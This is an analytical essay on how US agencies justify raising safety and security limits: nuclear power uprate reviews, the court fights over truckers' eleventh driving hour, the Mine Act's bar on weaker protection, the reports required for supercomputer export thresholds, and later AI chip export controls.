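### Faster reviews since 2024

NRC's *Power Uprate Review Readiness* gives May 2024 targets for review time of 6 months for the smallest class of raise, 9 for a stretch raise and 12 for an extended one. A presidential order of May 2025 told the NRC to set fixed deadlines of no more than 12 or 18 months for licensing decisions, including those on power uprates. According to the Department of Energy, another order called on it to help owners add at least 5 gigawatts of electricity through uprates by 2030. The country's need for electricity explains the hurry,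 but it is not evidence that a particular plant can run safely at higher power.

The agency is also changing how closely it reviews each part of an application. In Cusumano's *Graded Approach to Power Uprate Reviews*, slides by an NRC manager, staff sort a plant's systems into three groups. Systems that the raise will probably not affect, such as some ventilation equipment, get little review. If a raise affects a system but is unlikely to matter much for safety, staff check whether the existing analyses cover the new conditions, and look further if they do not. Staff review systems in detail if they have significant changes, high risk or results close to a regulatory limit.

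This applies the logic of the smallest class to separate parts of a large raise. It should save work, because a 15% raise does not put every pump and pipe outside its old analysis. It also depends on correctly predicting which parts the raise will affect, and that prediction failed at Quad Cities. Reviewers now know about steam dryers, but the advisory committee, which might notice the next overlooked part, will probably see fewer applications. According to NEI, NRC staff expect that most will not need the committee's review, except perhaps the first few and any with unusual features. The grading guidance was still a draft in May 2026, when NRC's *Public Meeting to Discuss Power Uprate Review Efficiencies* (2026) put proposed revisions on the agenda.

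The NRC's total was still 172 approved raises in 2026, according to its *Powering Up*, so the faster process has little record yet. The agency's *Expected Applications for Power Uprates* forecasts 32 applications by 2032, 20 of them for extended raises. In October 2026 the Department of Energy offered Constellation Energy, which took over Exelon's reactors, a loan of up to $5 billion for raises at eight plants (Patel 2026, *DOE Offers Constellation Up to $5B Loan*). The Institute for Energy Research's *Trump Department of Energy Offers Constellation Energy $5 Billion of Financing* lists Quad Cities among the eight.

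## Truck drivers' eleventh hour: a raise the courts sent back

When a reactor owner asks to run at higher power, NRC staff judge the owner's evidence. If an agency raises a limit it wrote itself, however, people harmed by the change may ask a court to review its reasons. Agencies have a stricter duty to explain themselves than Congress, whose laws mostly face only rational-basis review. A ten-year dispute over how long American truckers may drive shows how judges apply that duty when an agency raises a limit.

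### What an agency must explain

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies make rules, tells courts to set aside decisions that are arbitrary or capricious. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court explained that an agency must examine the relevant data and connect the facts it found to its choice, and that judges may not replace the agency's policy with one they prefer. The Department of Transportation had cancelled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, so the ruling meant that an agency needs reasons for loosening a safety rule as well as for adopting one.

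In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), five justices held that a change of policy does not, as such, need a stronger explanation than a new policy. The Federal Communications Commission had begun to penalise isolated swear words on television that it had earlier let pass. An agency changing position must show that it knows it is doing so, the statute must permit the new policy, and there must be good reasons for it. The agency must also believe the new policy is better, but a deliberate change is normally enough to show that. It does not have to convince a court that the new reasons are better than the old ones.

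An agency must, however, explain a new policy in more detail if it rests on facts that contradict the agency's earlier findings, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy. The Court applied the exception for reliance in *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016). For decades the Department of Labor had treated certain car dealership employees as exempt from overtime pay, and dealers had planned wages accordingly. The department then reversed itself with almost no explanation, so the Court refused to defer to the new rule.

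In *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), Justice Alito, writing for a unanimous Court, reduced the doctrine to whether an agency changed an existing policy and, if so, whether it showed that it knew this and offered good reasons. Makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids had complained that the Food and Drug Administration raised its standard of proof after telling them what to submit. The justices found no improper change on three of the four complaints, largely because the agency's guidance had been too vague to commit it to anything. The fourth concerned the agency's failure to read marketing plans that it had called critical, and the justices told a lower court to reconsider whether that error had mattered.

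Raising a limit is plainly a change, so any dispute will be about the reasons. Under *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009), an agency that raises a cap from 10 to 11 must explain why 11 is reasonable, much as if it were choosing a number for the first time. Justice Breyer and three colleagues, dissenting, would also have required the agency to explain why it had abandoned its earlier view. The difference matters when 10 and 11 are both defensible, because under the majority's test the agency may move to 11 on the ground that it now prefers that number. This resembles Holmes's view of where a legislature may draw a line. But an agency that earlier found danger between 10 and 11 must address that finding.

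### From ten hours to eleven

Federal limits on truckers' hours began in 1938, and in 1939 the Interstate Commerce Commission capped driving at 10 hours, as Ferro (2011), then head of the trucking regulator, told a congressional committee. The limits were meant to keep exhausted drivers off the road. In 1995 Congress ordered a review of the rules to reduce crashes caused by fatigue. A new agency, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), took over the job and published a proposal in 2000 and a rather different final rule in 2003.

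| For long-haul drivers | Old rule | 2000 proposal | 2003 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most driving before a long rest | 10 hours | 12 hours, counting all other work | 11 hours |
| Length of the working day | 15 hours, not counting breaks | 14 hours, including 2 hours of breaks | 14 hours, counting breaks |
| Daily rest | 8 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Weekly rest | None required | 32 to 56 hours | None required, but 34 hours off restarts the weekly count |

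Under the old rule a trucker could drive for 10 hours, rest for 8 and start again, so each working day could begin six hours earlier than the last. FMCSA wanted drivers closer to a 24-hour rhythm with time for a full night's sleep, and the 2003 rule partly achieved this. A trucker who alternated the longest drive with the shortest rest would have driven 10 of every 18 hours under the old rule and 11 of every 21 under the new one, a drop from 13.3 hours of driving per day to 12.6.

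Other parts of the rule had the opposite effect. Drivers could not drive after 60 hours of work in seven days, but the new restart let them begin that count again after 34 hours off, so a driver could now work up to 77 hours in seven days. The rule also allowed an eleventh hour of driving before a long rest, whatever happened to the daily average.

FMCSA therefore proposed a trade, arguing that a shorter working day and a longer rest would make up for the extra hour of driving. The extra hour was also worth money to trucking companies, and judges later noted that the agency had used it to help offset the cost of the tighter provisions. So the original reason for the limit, preventing fatigue, did not itself favour the raise. FMCSA needed evidence of how much risk the eleventh hour added and how much the other changes removed.

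### Two rulings against the agency

Public Citizen, a consumer group, and others sued in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to agency rules. In *Public Citizen v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2004), three judges cancelled the whole rule because FMCSA had ignored Congress's requirement to make sure that driving did not harm truckers' health. FMCSA had considered only whether unhealthy drivers crash more often, and the judges pointed out that this was a different question from whether long hours make drivers ill.

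Judge David Sentelle, who wrote the opinion, also doubted the justification for the eleventh hour, though he did not decide the point. FMCSA had conceded that studies showed performance falling after the eighth hour on duty and getting worse "geometrically during the 10th and 11th hours." It cited no study showing that a 14-hour working day would compensate for this decline. It mentioned 12 studies behind the rule as a whole but never said which supported 11 hours of driving. The agency's lawyers named several in their brief, but that was too late because an agency must give its own reasons when it acts.

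FMCSA had also relied on a cost-benefit analysis. Because the agency lacked good data on how much driving tires people, it assumed in its model that an hour of driving was no more tiring than an hour of rest. The model therefore predicted the same risk for a trucker ten hours into a drive as for one who had just rested for ten hours. Sentelle called this circular, since the agency had left out the danger of long driving and then used the result to defend longer driving. He suggested that the agency could have extrapolated from crash rates at shorter hours.

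Within weeks, Congress passed a law, signed on 30 September 2004, that kept the 2003 rule in force for up to a year while FMCSA wrote a replacement that addressed the court's objections. The agency's 2005 rule kept the 11-hour driving limit and changed only how drivers could split their rest in a truck's sleeping compartment.

This time FMCSA did estimate the effect of long driving hours. It commissioned a study of a national database of more than 50,000 truck accidents from 1991 to 2002. For each hour of driving, the study gave the share of fatal truck crashes in which the driver was tired. The share was below 1% in the first hour, 4.4% in the tenth, 9.6% in the eleventh, and 25% for the thirteenth hour and later.

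FMCSA fitted a smooth curve to these figures before using them in its model, placing the 25% figure at hour 17 instead of hour 13. This stretched the steep part of the curve to the right and lowered its value at hour 11. The agency then divided each hour's value by the average for hours 1 to 11. In the model, the eleventh hour was only 30% riskier than the tenth, although the fatigue share in the data more than doubled between those hours. The curve caused this difference, because dividing both hours' values by the same average does not change their ratio.

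In *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, Inc. v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2007), the D.C. Circuit struck down the 11-hour limit and the 34-hour restart. Public Citizen won its challenge, while the truckers' association lost its own claims, which concerned other parts of the rule. FMCSA had disclosed its method only when it published the final rule, so nobody could comment on it. It had not explained why it used hour 17 or why it divided by the average. At the hearing, its lawyer said that crashes after the twelfth hour had happened at about hour 17 on average, but the agency had published neither the calculation nor the data. The agency had also tested a higher risk for the eleventh hour and still found 11 hours more cost-effective, but it did not argue that the higher figure was enough to account for both alleged errors.

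The judges did not rule on whether the statistics were sound, and they did not find that 11 hours was too long. The crash data do not settle whether it is. Public Citizen said they showed that the risk of a fatal crash more than doubled between the tenth and eleventh hours, but the figures gave the share of fatal crashes that involved fatigue. If fatal crashes from other causes happen at the same rate in both hours, then for every 100 of those there would be about 5 fatigue crashes in the tenth hour and 11 in the eleventh, so total fatal crashes would rise by about 6%. FMCSA also warned that the database contained few fatigue crashes at the longest hours.

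### Why eleven hours survived

The 11-hour limit outlasted both rulings. FMCSA's *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2007), a temporary rule, restored it from 27 December of that year. In 2008 the agency reissued the 2005 rule with a longer explanation. Its opponents sued again, and FMCSA agreed to reconsider. In 2010 it proposed a limit of either 10 or 11 hours and said it favoured 10.

By then researchers had studied truckers who could legally drive an eleventh hour, and their findings conflicted. At Penn State, Jovanis (2005) found in the 2004 records of three national companies that crash risk was level for six hours and then climbed, until in the eleventh hour it was more than three times the risk in the first. FMCSA thought the study included too little driving in the eleventh hour. Richard Hanowski of Virginia Tech analysed 2.3 million miles of driving recorded by instruments in working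 trucks. He found that the first hour was the riskiest and that there was no statistically significant difference in risk among hours 2 to 11, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking.

Newer research narrowed the disagreement but did not end it. In *The Impact of Driving, Non-Driving Work, and Rest Breaks on Driving Performance*, Blanco, Hanowski and colleagues (2011) recorded 97 drivers for four weeks and counted events such as drifting out of a lane. These became more common as the hours went by, but the eleventh hour was not significantly worse than the tenth. New York's transport department objected that the eleventh hour had the highest rate of events in the raw data. The researchers had reduced their counts to whether any event occurred in each hour, which discarded over 59% of the eleventh-hour events and made that hour look the safest. FMCSA agreed that this method could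 hide a real difference.

Jovanis also did a larger study, of 1,564 drivers. Among companies that combine many customers' goods in one truck, the odds of a crash rose steadily with driving time and were highest in the eleventh hour. Among those that carry full loads for one customer, he found no consistent trend, and only 9 of 318 crashes happened in the eleventh hour. Many truckers did not use the extra hour. Most of the large companies that gave FMCSA figures put its use at 6% to 15%.

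FMCSA's final rule, *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2011), kept the 11-hour limit. The agency accepted that risk generally grows with time at work, but the data were not enough to show a statistically significant difference between any two neighbouring hours, and it concluded that it did not yet have adequate grounds for a change. It estimated that a 10-hour limit might save more lives at a higher cost, but that an 11-hour limit gave larger net benefits in most of the cases it modelled. A package of changes with a 10-hour limit would have cut the industry's productivity by about 2.7%, compared with 1.2% for the same package with an 11-hour limit.

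This reasoning favoured whichever limit was already in force. If FMCSA had required a significant difference between neighbouring hours before changing the limit in 2003, it would have stayed at 10. If an agency required the same proof before refusing a raise, it could go from 11 to 12 and then to 13, since no single step would stand out in the data. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety and other safety groups argued that 11 hours had never had support, so FMCSA needed no new evidence to withdraw it. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, urged the agency to choose the lower number while the science was incomplete. Some companies had redrawn their routes to use the longer day. *Fox* requires an agency to consider that kind of reliance, which after 2004 counted against going back to 10.

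Public Citizen challenged the 2011 rule as well, and the industry sued over its new restrictions. In *American Trucking Associations, Inc. v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2013), the D.C. Circuit first considered whether anyone had the right to challenge the eleventh hour. Voters who challenged the doubling of campaign donation limits had failed at this stage. One challenger here, Dana Logan, was a truck driver whose employer's schedule sometimes required the full 11 hours. FMCSA replied that its rule only permitted those hours and that her employer required them. Judge Janice Rogers Brown rejected this argument because companies would predictably use the time the agency had allowed. A person can therefore have the right to challenge a raised limit if it lets someone else impose the extra amount on them.

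Logan and Public Citizen lost on the merits. Brown thought FMCSA had carelessly described its conclusion as though it needed proof before it could protect safety, but had in fact weighed a 10-hour limit and found the case for it too weak. The agency had modelled 18 scenarios, in which fatigue caused between 7% and 18% of crashes. The truckers' side put the figure near 2%, and Public Citizen put it at 13% or more. Because the parties' estimates were so far apart, the judges would not second-guess a range in between. Brown wrote that the agency had won through "an artless war of attrition" rather than the quality of its rulemaking.

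In the same opinion, the judges cited *Fox* and accepted FMCSA's decision to limit drivers to one 34-hour restart a week as a reasonable response to new evidence. The agency had once dismissed the idea that drivers would use the restart to fit in extra work, but drivers and companies then said at public meetings that this was happening. But the judges struck down a compulsory 30-minute break for local drivers, because FMCSA had long treated local and long-distance trucking as different and gave no reason for applying the break to both.

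### Laws that forbid weaker protection

FMCSA could raise truckers' hours because the law let it weigh safety against cost. Congress gave miners a firmer guarantee in the Mine Act of 1977, under which no new health or safety standard may "reduce the protection afforded miners" by an existing one. In 1989 the D.C. Circuit read this to forbid any reduction in safety, whatever the gain in efficiency.

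The court applied the provision to mine inspections in 2019. From 1979 to 2017, operators of metal and other non-coal mines could inspect a workplace at any time during a shift. In January 2017 the Mine Safety and Health Administration required them to inspect each workplace before miners began work and to record every hazard. In April 2018 it allowed them to inspect as miners began work and to leave promptly fixed hazards out of the record. Two unions sued.

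The agency argued that miners would still hear of hazards before meeting them, but the 2018 rule did not require operators to warn them that early. The agency had also found in 2017 that miners might be exposed to hazards if inspections came after work began, and it did not explain why it now thought otherwise. Government lawyers defending the 2017 rule had compared a late inspection to testing a ladder after climbing half of it. Two of the three judges held that the agency had not shown that the 2018 rule protected miners equally well on either point, and they restored the 2017 rule. The third judge would have deferred to the agency on the records.

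Under a law like this, FMCSA would have had more difficulty justifying the eleventh hour in 2003. It could still have defended the change as part of a package, because the D.C. Circuit has let the mine agency judge a new standard as a whole by its net effect on safety. But FMCSA would have had to show that longer rests fully made up for longer driving, and it could not have counted savings for trucking companies. By 2011 the same law would not have helped those who wanted to return to 10 hours, because it protects whatever standard exists at the time, which was then 11 hours.

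That also makes such a law crude. The strict inspection rule had been in effect for only three days when the agency first withdrew it, yet it became the minimum standard for every later rule. A regulator that knows it cannot undo a strict rule may hesitate to adopt one whose benefits are uncertain.

### A dispute over how far the doctrine reaches

The D.C. Circuit commented on the change-in-position doctrine again in February 2026, in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*. Immigrant groups wanted to stop the Internal Revenue Service from giving taxpayers' addresses to immigration officials, arguing in part that the agency had changed its view of the law without explaining why. The court held that the statute clearly allowed the disclosure.

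Judge Harry Edwards added that *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, had weakened challenges of this kind. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Edwards thought that if they find the statute plainly supports the agency's new reading, sending the matter back for a better explanation would be "a useless formality."

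Reed Shaw, a lawyer at the group Governing for Impact, replied in Notice & Comment's *The Change-in-Position Doctrine After Centro de Trabajadores (D.C. Cir.)* that the remarks apply only to questions of what a statute means. An agency that uses discretion Congress gave it must still explain a change, consider reliance and deal with its own earlier findings. The free-market Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* likewise ties the remarks to cases of pure statutory interpretation. On that reading, the remarks would not have helped FMCSA in 2004 or 2007. Its statute required it to protect safety and drivers' health but set no number of hours, so the choice of 11 depended on evidence about fatigue and cost.

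In June 2026 a district judge in Washington, who is bound by D.C. Circuit rulings, still required a full explanation from the IRS. Developers claiming clean-energy tax credits must show when they began construction, and for years they could do so by spending 5% of a project's cost. The IRS had issued a notice withdrawing that option and leaving only a test based on physical work. According to Federal Tax Procedure's *DC District Court Vacates IRS Notice* (2026), the judge called this a significant change of position and cancelled the notice because the agency had not adequately justified it.

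## Supercomputer export thresholds: a law that required reasons for every raise

The D.C. Circuit examined the reasons for truckers' eleventh hour only because people sued. For powerful computers, by contrast, Congress passed a law in 1997 that required the President to justify each raise in the export threshold and listed what the justification had to cover.

The threshold was the speed above which an American company needed a Commerce Department licence to send a computer to China, India, Israel, Pakistan or Russia. Those countries belonged to "tier 3", a group of about 50 that officials thought might use the machines for weapons or pass them on. Sales to Japan and Western Europe needed no licence, while the government essentially banned sales to countries such as Iran and North Korea. Officials worried about the military uses of fast computers, which include designing aircraft and submarines,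 breaking codes and simulating nuclear explosions.

Officials calculated a computer's speed from its design, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The table shows the speed above which a sale to a civilian buyer in tier 3 needed a licence. The first two figures predate the tiers, which began in 1996, and are the general thresholds of their time. The figures come from government auditors and from McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), a Congressional Research Service report.

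| Announced | Threshold | Multiple of the previous threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | 7.7 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | 4.7 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | 1.6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | 3.0 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | 2.2 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | New measure |

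*Export Controls* (2002), a report by the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which examines the executive branch for Congress, counted seven revisions to the threshold between 1993 and January 2002, four of them in the last two years of that period. Together they raised the threshold nearly a thousandfold. Until August 2000, military buyers in tier 3 countries faced a lower threshold than civilian ones.

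Some of this rise was unavoidable. Most new desktop computers in 2004 scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, or 30 to 60 times the 1992 threshold. If the government had never raised it, companies would have needed a licence to send an office computer to India. The dispute was about how far and how fast to raise the threshold, and on what evidence.

### What Congress wanted to know

In 1996 the Clinton administration stopped requiring licences for most civilian sales and left companies to find out who their customers were. The next year several powerful computers reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military user without a licence, according to LegiStorm's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*, a summary of a GAO review. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe reports that Russia installed 16 IBM machines at the site where Soviet scientists had designed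 the hydrogen bomb, and that a Hong Kong distributor sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a weapons research institute run by the Chinese army.

Congress responded in November 1997 with the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998. Under section 1211, which the U.S. Code reprints, companies had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, Energy or State objected within ten days, the company needed a licence. The President could raise the notification level, but first had to send Congress a report and then wait. The wait was originally six months, and Congress cut it to 60 days in October 2000. Each report had to do at least the following:

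- address how far computers between the old level and the new one were available from other countries;
- address all the militarily significant uses of computers at the new level;
- assess how those uses would affect American national security.

This comes close to defining a fresh justification. The item on availability concerns whether controlling machines in the band still achieves anything, and the items on uses and security concern the harm those machines could do. Another law, passed in 2000, required GAO to check each proposed change.

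### Machines that were supposed to be everywhere

The 1996 raise came before the law, but later raises followed similar reasoning. The administration relied on a Stanford University study that called these computers uncontrollable because they were available around the world and the government lacked the resources to police them. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), the study had no empirical evidence for this conclusion. Subsidiaries of American manufacturers dominated the foreign market, and their only global competitors were three Japanese companies, two of which told GAO that they had sold nothing to tier 3 countries. Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom had their own export controls.

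President Clinton sent the first report under the new law in July 1999, when he raised the civilian threshold from 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS. The report justified the new figure with Intel's forecast that a computer with eight of its processors would reach 12,251 MTOPS by mid-2000. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) agreed that computers were getting faster but disputed that eight-processor machines could no longer be controlled. An industry study forecast sales of fewer than 200,000 of them in 2000, whereas the Defense Department put the number in the millions. Three of the largest sellers said customers who wanted to add one of the Intel processors had to come back to them to have it modified.

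The auditors could not test the argument further, because neither the President's report nor any regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". GAO recommended that Commerce define both. Commerce replied that the terms required judgement.

The next administration's forecast was the least accurate. President George W. Bush's report of December 2001 supported a raise from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, the approximate speed of a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. It said such servers would be widely available in early 2002 and listed ten companies as makers. GAO contacted all ten and found that, as of May 2002, only Unisys was making a 32-processor Itanium server. Others said they would not introduce one that year or had no plans to, because there was little software or demand for such a powerful machine. A market research firm had recorded no shipments in the first quarter.

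The forecast came from an alliance of American computer companies, which had written to Commerce in August 2001 to request a higher threshold. Its representatives told officials that the servers would soon flood the market. Commerce did not carry out the formal study of foreign supply that its regulations describe. Its officials first told GAO that industry had made its case informally, and senior officials later said that the department lacked the resources for a study. Commerce defended the raise by saying that it had analysed the world market and consulted other agencies and foreign governments, but it gave GAO no document containing that analysis.

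Little trade depended on the raise. In 2001 companies applied for 16 licences for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and officials approved all but one. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold none of these systems to China, Russia or India that year.

### Military uses inside the band

The reports also left out most of the military uses. A 1998 study for the Defense and Commerce departments had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The report supporting that threshold in August 2000 covered 22 of them, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). Forty-seven of the 172 applications ran on computers between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range at issue. The Defense agency responsible for this part of the report said it had no resources for its own review, so it had picked three of the study's ten categories.

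The next raise took the limit to 85,000 MTOPS. In *Export Controls*, Westin (2001) told the Senate on GAO's behalf that computers up to that speed could run all but four of the 194 applications in the same study. By 2002, computers at or below the proposed limit of 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs.

These figures show that the bands contained serious uses, but they don't show where the threshold should have been. The 1999 report said that militaries use computers of every speed and that engineers buy the fastest machine they can afford, whatever the job needs. On that view, no speed separates harmless computers from dangerous ones, and a complete list of uses would not have helped anyone choose between 20,000 and 28,000. This is a fair objection to the list, but a weaker excuse for omitting the effect on national security, because a weapons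 designer who can do the same work faster still gains something.

None of the reports GAO reviewed assessed that effect. The 1999 report instead discussed how much the American military depends on a strong American computer industry. Defense and Commerce defended this focus as addressing the most serious security issue. The 2001 report said that fast computers would be of little or no value to countries without the experience to use them, but the two 2000 reports had said that Russia and China had the necessary expertise. In April 2001 the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency had concluded that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to Chinese weapons designers.

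A proper answer would have been difficult to give. The 1998 study reported that the national security agencies had given few answers when asked which countries could put such computers to productive use, and it suggested that the government was not collecting the information systematically. GAO recommended in 1998 that the Defense Department do the analysis, and Defense had still not done it in 2006.

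By then the Defense Department had a different argument. It told GAO that military applications were so numerous and varied, and computers changed so quickly, that a comprehensive analysis was "impractical". It added that computers last only three to six years, so many past exports were already becoming obsolete. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) answered that a machine too old for the American government might still have military uses elsewhere. It also noted that the administration had never told Congress the requirement was impractical or asked for relief from it.

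Between February 1998 and September 2000 companies completed 3,764 notifications of planned sales. Commerce asked for a licence application in 204 cases, and 165 of these, about 4% of all the planned sales, did not end in an approved licence. Officials rejected only 12 outright and returned the rest, some because of worries about the buyer and some because information was missing. The files identified the intended buyer of each machine, so they could have helped the President to describe who would gain from a higher threshold. Instead, the January 2001 raise set the notification level and the licence threshold at the same figure, which ended routine advance review of sales below it.

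### "Can no longer be controlled"

The government controlled exports of fast computers because they could help a rival military, and it raised the threshold because it could not stop rivals from getting them. The 1999 report conceded that computers in the band had militarily significant uses and would have needed controls if they had not been so widely available.

This is a change of reason, like raising the school speed limit for the sake of the buses, though it is perhaps closer to a council removing the limit because drivers ignore it. The council may be right, but its argument depends on whether drivers really ignore the limit, not on how safe the children are at the higher speed.

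Advances in linking ordinary computers into clusters, which divide a large calculation among many machines, supported the argument. A Commerce advisory committee reported in May 1999 that people had used easily available parts to build clusters with a speed of about 70,000 MTOPS, when the threshold for a single machine was 7,000. GAO itself concluded in December 2000 that the control system was ineffective because it could not prevent people from building such clusters, and its report included a photograph of one at a research centre in India.

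The administration used this evidence oddly. Its reports of February and August 2000 mentioned clusters but did not say that clusters had already passed the new thresholds, which the reports based on the expected speed of single machines. In January 2001 the President relied on clusters, but on those projected for the end of the year. Westin pointed out that a company could therefore ship a single powerful machine nearly a year before the Defense Department expected the buyer to be able to match it by linking smaller ones.

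Clusters were also not a full substitute for single fast computers at the time. Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were easier to build than to run, because operators without a vendor's software had to do much of the job scheduling and data movement by hand. An October 2001 Defense Department analysis found that clusters did not match the performance of single machines from American vendors, and it advised against using foreign clusters as a reason to lift controls on all classes of fast computers. Two of the department's offices thought clustering had made the controls useless, but its intelligence and technology security agencies thought countries of concern still faced significant obstacles.

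In 2002 the State Department made the clearest case that the controls were futile. It agreed that the President's report had gaps but did not agree that they undermined its main finding. It said weapons designers could do the vast majority of their work on uncontrolled machines, although it "may take slightly longer". It added that some of the countries subject to the controls might be among the best at writing software for clusters.

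I think State had the stronger argument about the direction of the policy, but "slightly longer" needed evidence. A licence requirement was hardly worth the trouble if it delayed a weapons programme by a week, but it was working if the delay was two years. The reports did not assess security effects, so Congress could not tell from them which was closer to the truth.

Each relaxation also made the next claim of wide availability easier to support, because it put more computing power on the world market. American companies and their partners made most of the machines whose availability the reports described. In 1999 American rules already let companies sell processors of up to 1,900 MTOPS to civilian users in China and Russia, who could assemble them into larger computers. The threshold could therefore keep rising even if each claim was true when made.

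### A new measure that was also a raise

By 2000 officials and manufacturers agreed that MTOPS no longer measured computers well. The formula counted simple operations that cheap chips perform in large numbers, which could double a machine's apparent ability at scientific work. It also underrated vector computers, expensive machines that applied one instruction to a long row of numbers at once and did particularly well on some military problems.

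In April 2006 the government replaced the formula with a measure called Adjusted Peak Performance, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The measure is the number of high-precision calculations a computer can perform each second, multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors and by 0.3 for others. Its unit is the weighted teraflop, or a trillion calculations per second after the weighting. At a threshold of 0.75, a vector computer needed a licence above 0.75 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.83 trillion calculations per second, and any other computer above 0.75 ÷ 0.3, or 2.5 trillion. The control was therefore strictest for vector computers, specialised machines that few companies made, where it had the best chance of working.

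This reason was better than the earlier ones, because if a control fails when ordinary machines are everywhere, it makes sense to focus on less common machines. But the choice of 0.75 was hard to check. The bureau cited American tests and purchases, the government's ability to control the most advanced machines, and the speed of Chinese clusters on a public list of the world's 500 fastest computers. GAO could not tell from this material why the agencies preferred 0.75 to the other thresholds they had considered, because the agencies had not recorded their steps. Commerce answered that officials had compared the public list with Defense Department tests and found that the two agreed.

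The change of units also hid a raise in the threshold. Since 2002 Commerce had licensed 29 computers for export with extensive conditions. Under the new threshold, all but one of them could have gone to China, India or Russia without a licence or conditions. The President's report did not mention this, and no one could have noticed it from the two figures alone, 190,000 of one unit and 0.75 of another.

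In 2002 the Commerce Secretary, Donald Evans, told GAO that only a change in the law could replace MTOPS, because the 1997 law names that measure. In January 2006 McLoughlin and Fergusson also thought the new measure might need congressional approval. President Bush instead announced it in a report under the existing law, which still names MTOPS.

### Why weak reports did not stop a raise

GAO reviewed the report for every raise from 1999 to 2006 and found that none of the reports met the law's requirements, but all of the raises took effect.

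The President's report had to address whether the machines were available abroad and how the raise would affect security, but the law did not require either finding to support the raise. A President who reported that a raise would help Chinese weapons designers could still have gone ahead. The law also did not let a committee reject an incomplete report. The new level took effect at the end of the waiting period unless Congress passed another law to stop it, which the President could veto.

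The waiting period applied only to the level at which companies had to notify Commerce, and the President could raise the licence threshold separately. In July 1999 the civilian licence threshold rose on the day of the announcement, and the notification level followed six months later. In January 2001 the licence threshold rose immediately to 85,000 MTOPS, and the notification level reached the same figure on 20 March. When Westin testified on 15 March, the increase in the licence threshold, which was the more important change, was already two months old.

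GAO could recommend changes but not require them. Commerce and Defense rejected its 2000 recommendation to convene a panel of experts. They said they were already studying the problem but sent no documents when GAO asked for evidence. In 2002 GAO suggested that Congress require the administration to comply with the existing law before raising the threshold again. Courts offered no alternative, because export-control law exempted decisions made under it from the kind of review that sent the rule on truckers' hours back to FMCSA.

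Congress was divided about whether it wanted the requirement. Computer companies gained from each raise and campaigned for more, while any harm would fall on the public and might stay secret. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against an amendment to repeal the computer provisions of the 1997 law, so the requirement stayed in place, but Congress did nothing to enforce it.

The reports had some use. Because the 2001 report named ten manufacturers, GAO could call them and establish within months that nine did not make the product. Without the law, the claim about these manufacturers would probably have stayed in a private letter from the industry. The criticism also had some effect, though slowly. In 2004 Commerce convened the panel of experts it had earlier called unnecessary, and the panel agreed to replace MTOPS.

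### The duty since 2006, and the move to AI chips

The reporting duty continued after the controversy ended. In 2016 the threshold rose from 8.0 to 12.5 weighted teraflops, nearly 17 times its 2006 value. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) explained the change as part of an agreement among 41 countries that coordinate their export controls, and noted that the President's report had gone to Congress on 1 June. The President had also sent reports for the raises in 2011 and 2014. President Trump delegated the reporting duty to the Secretary of Commerce in 2017. Congress repealed most of the old export-control act in 2018, but the April 2026 printing of the U.S. Code still contains the 1997 duty and the delegation.

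By then the main dispute had moved from whole computers to the chips used for AI. Since October 2023 the principal threshold for sales to China has been a "total processing performance" score of 4,800. The score is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers therefore scores 4,800. Unlike training compute, the score measures only how fast the hardware can run.

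The government both tightened and loosened these controls during 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have extended chip licensing to most of the world, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. In April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip the company had designed to stay below the thresholds. In July the government told Nvidia that it would grant the licences.

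In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell a much stronger chip, the H200, to approved customers in China, with the American government taking 25% of the proceeds. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the licence threshold. Trump argued partly that American customers were already moving to newer chips, which the deal excluded. Like the MTOPS raises, that reason depends on how advanced the newest products are, and it has little bearing on what a buyer could do with an H200.

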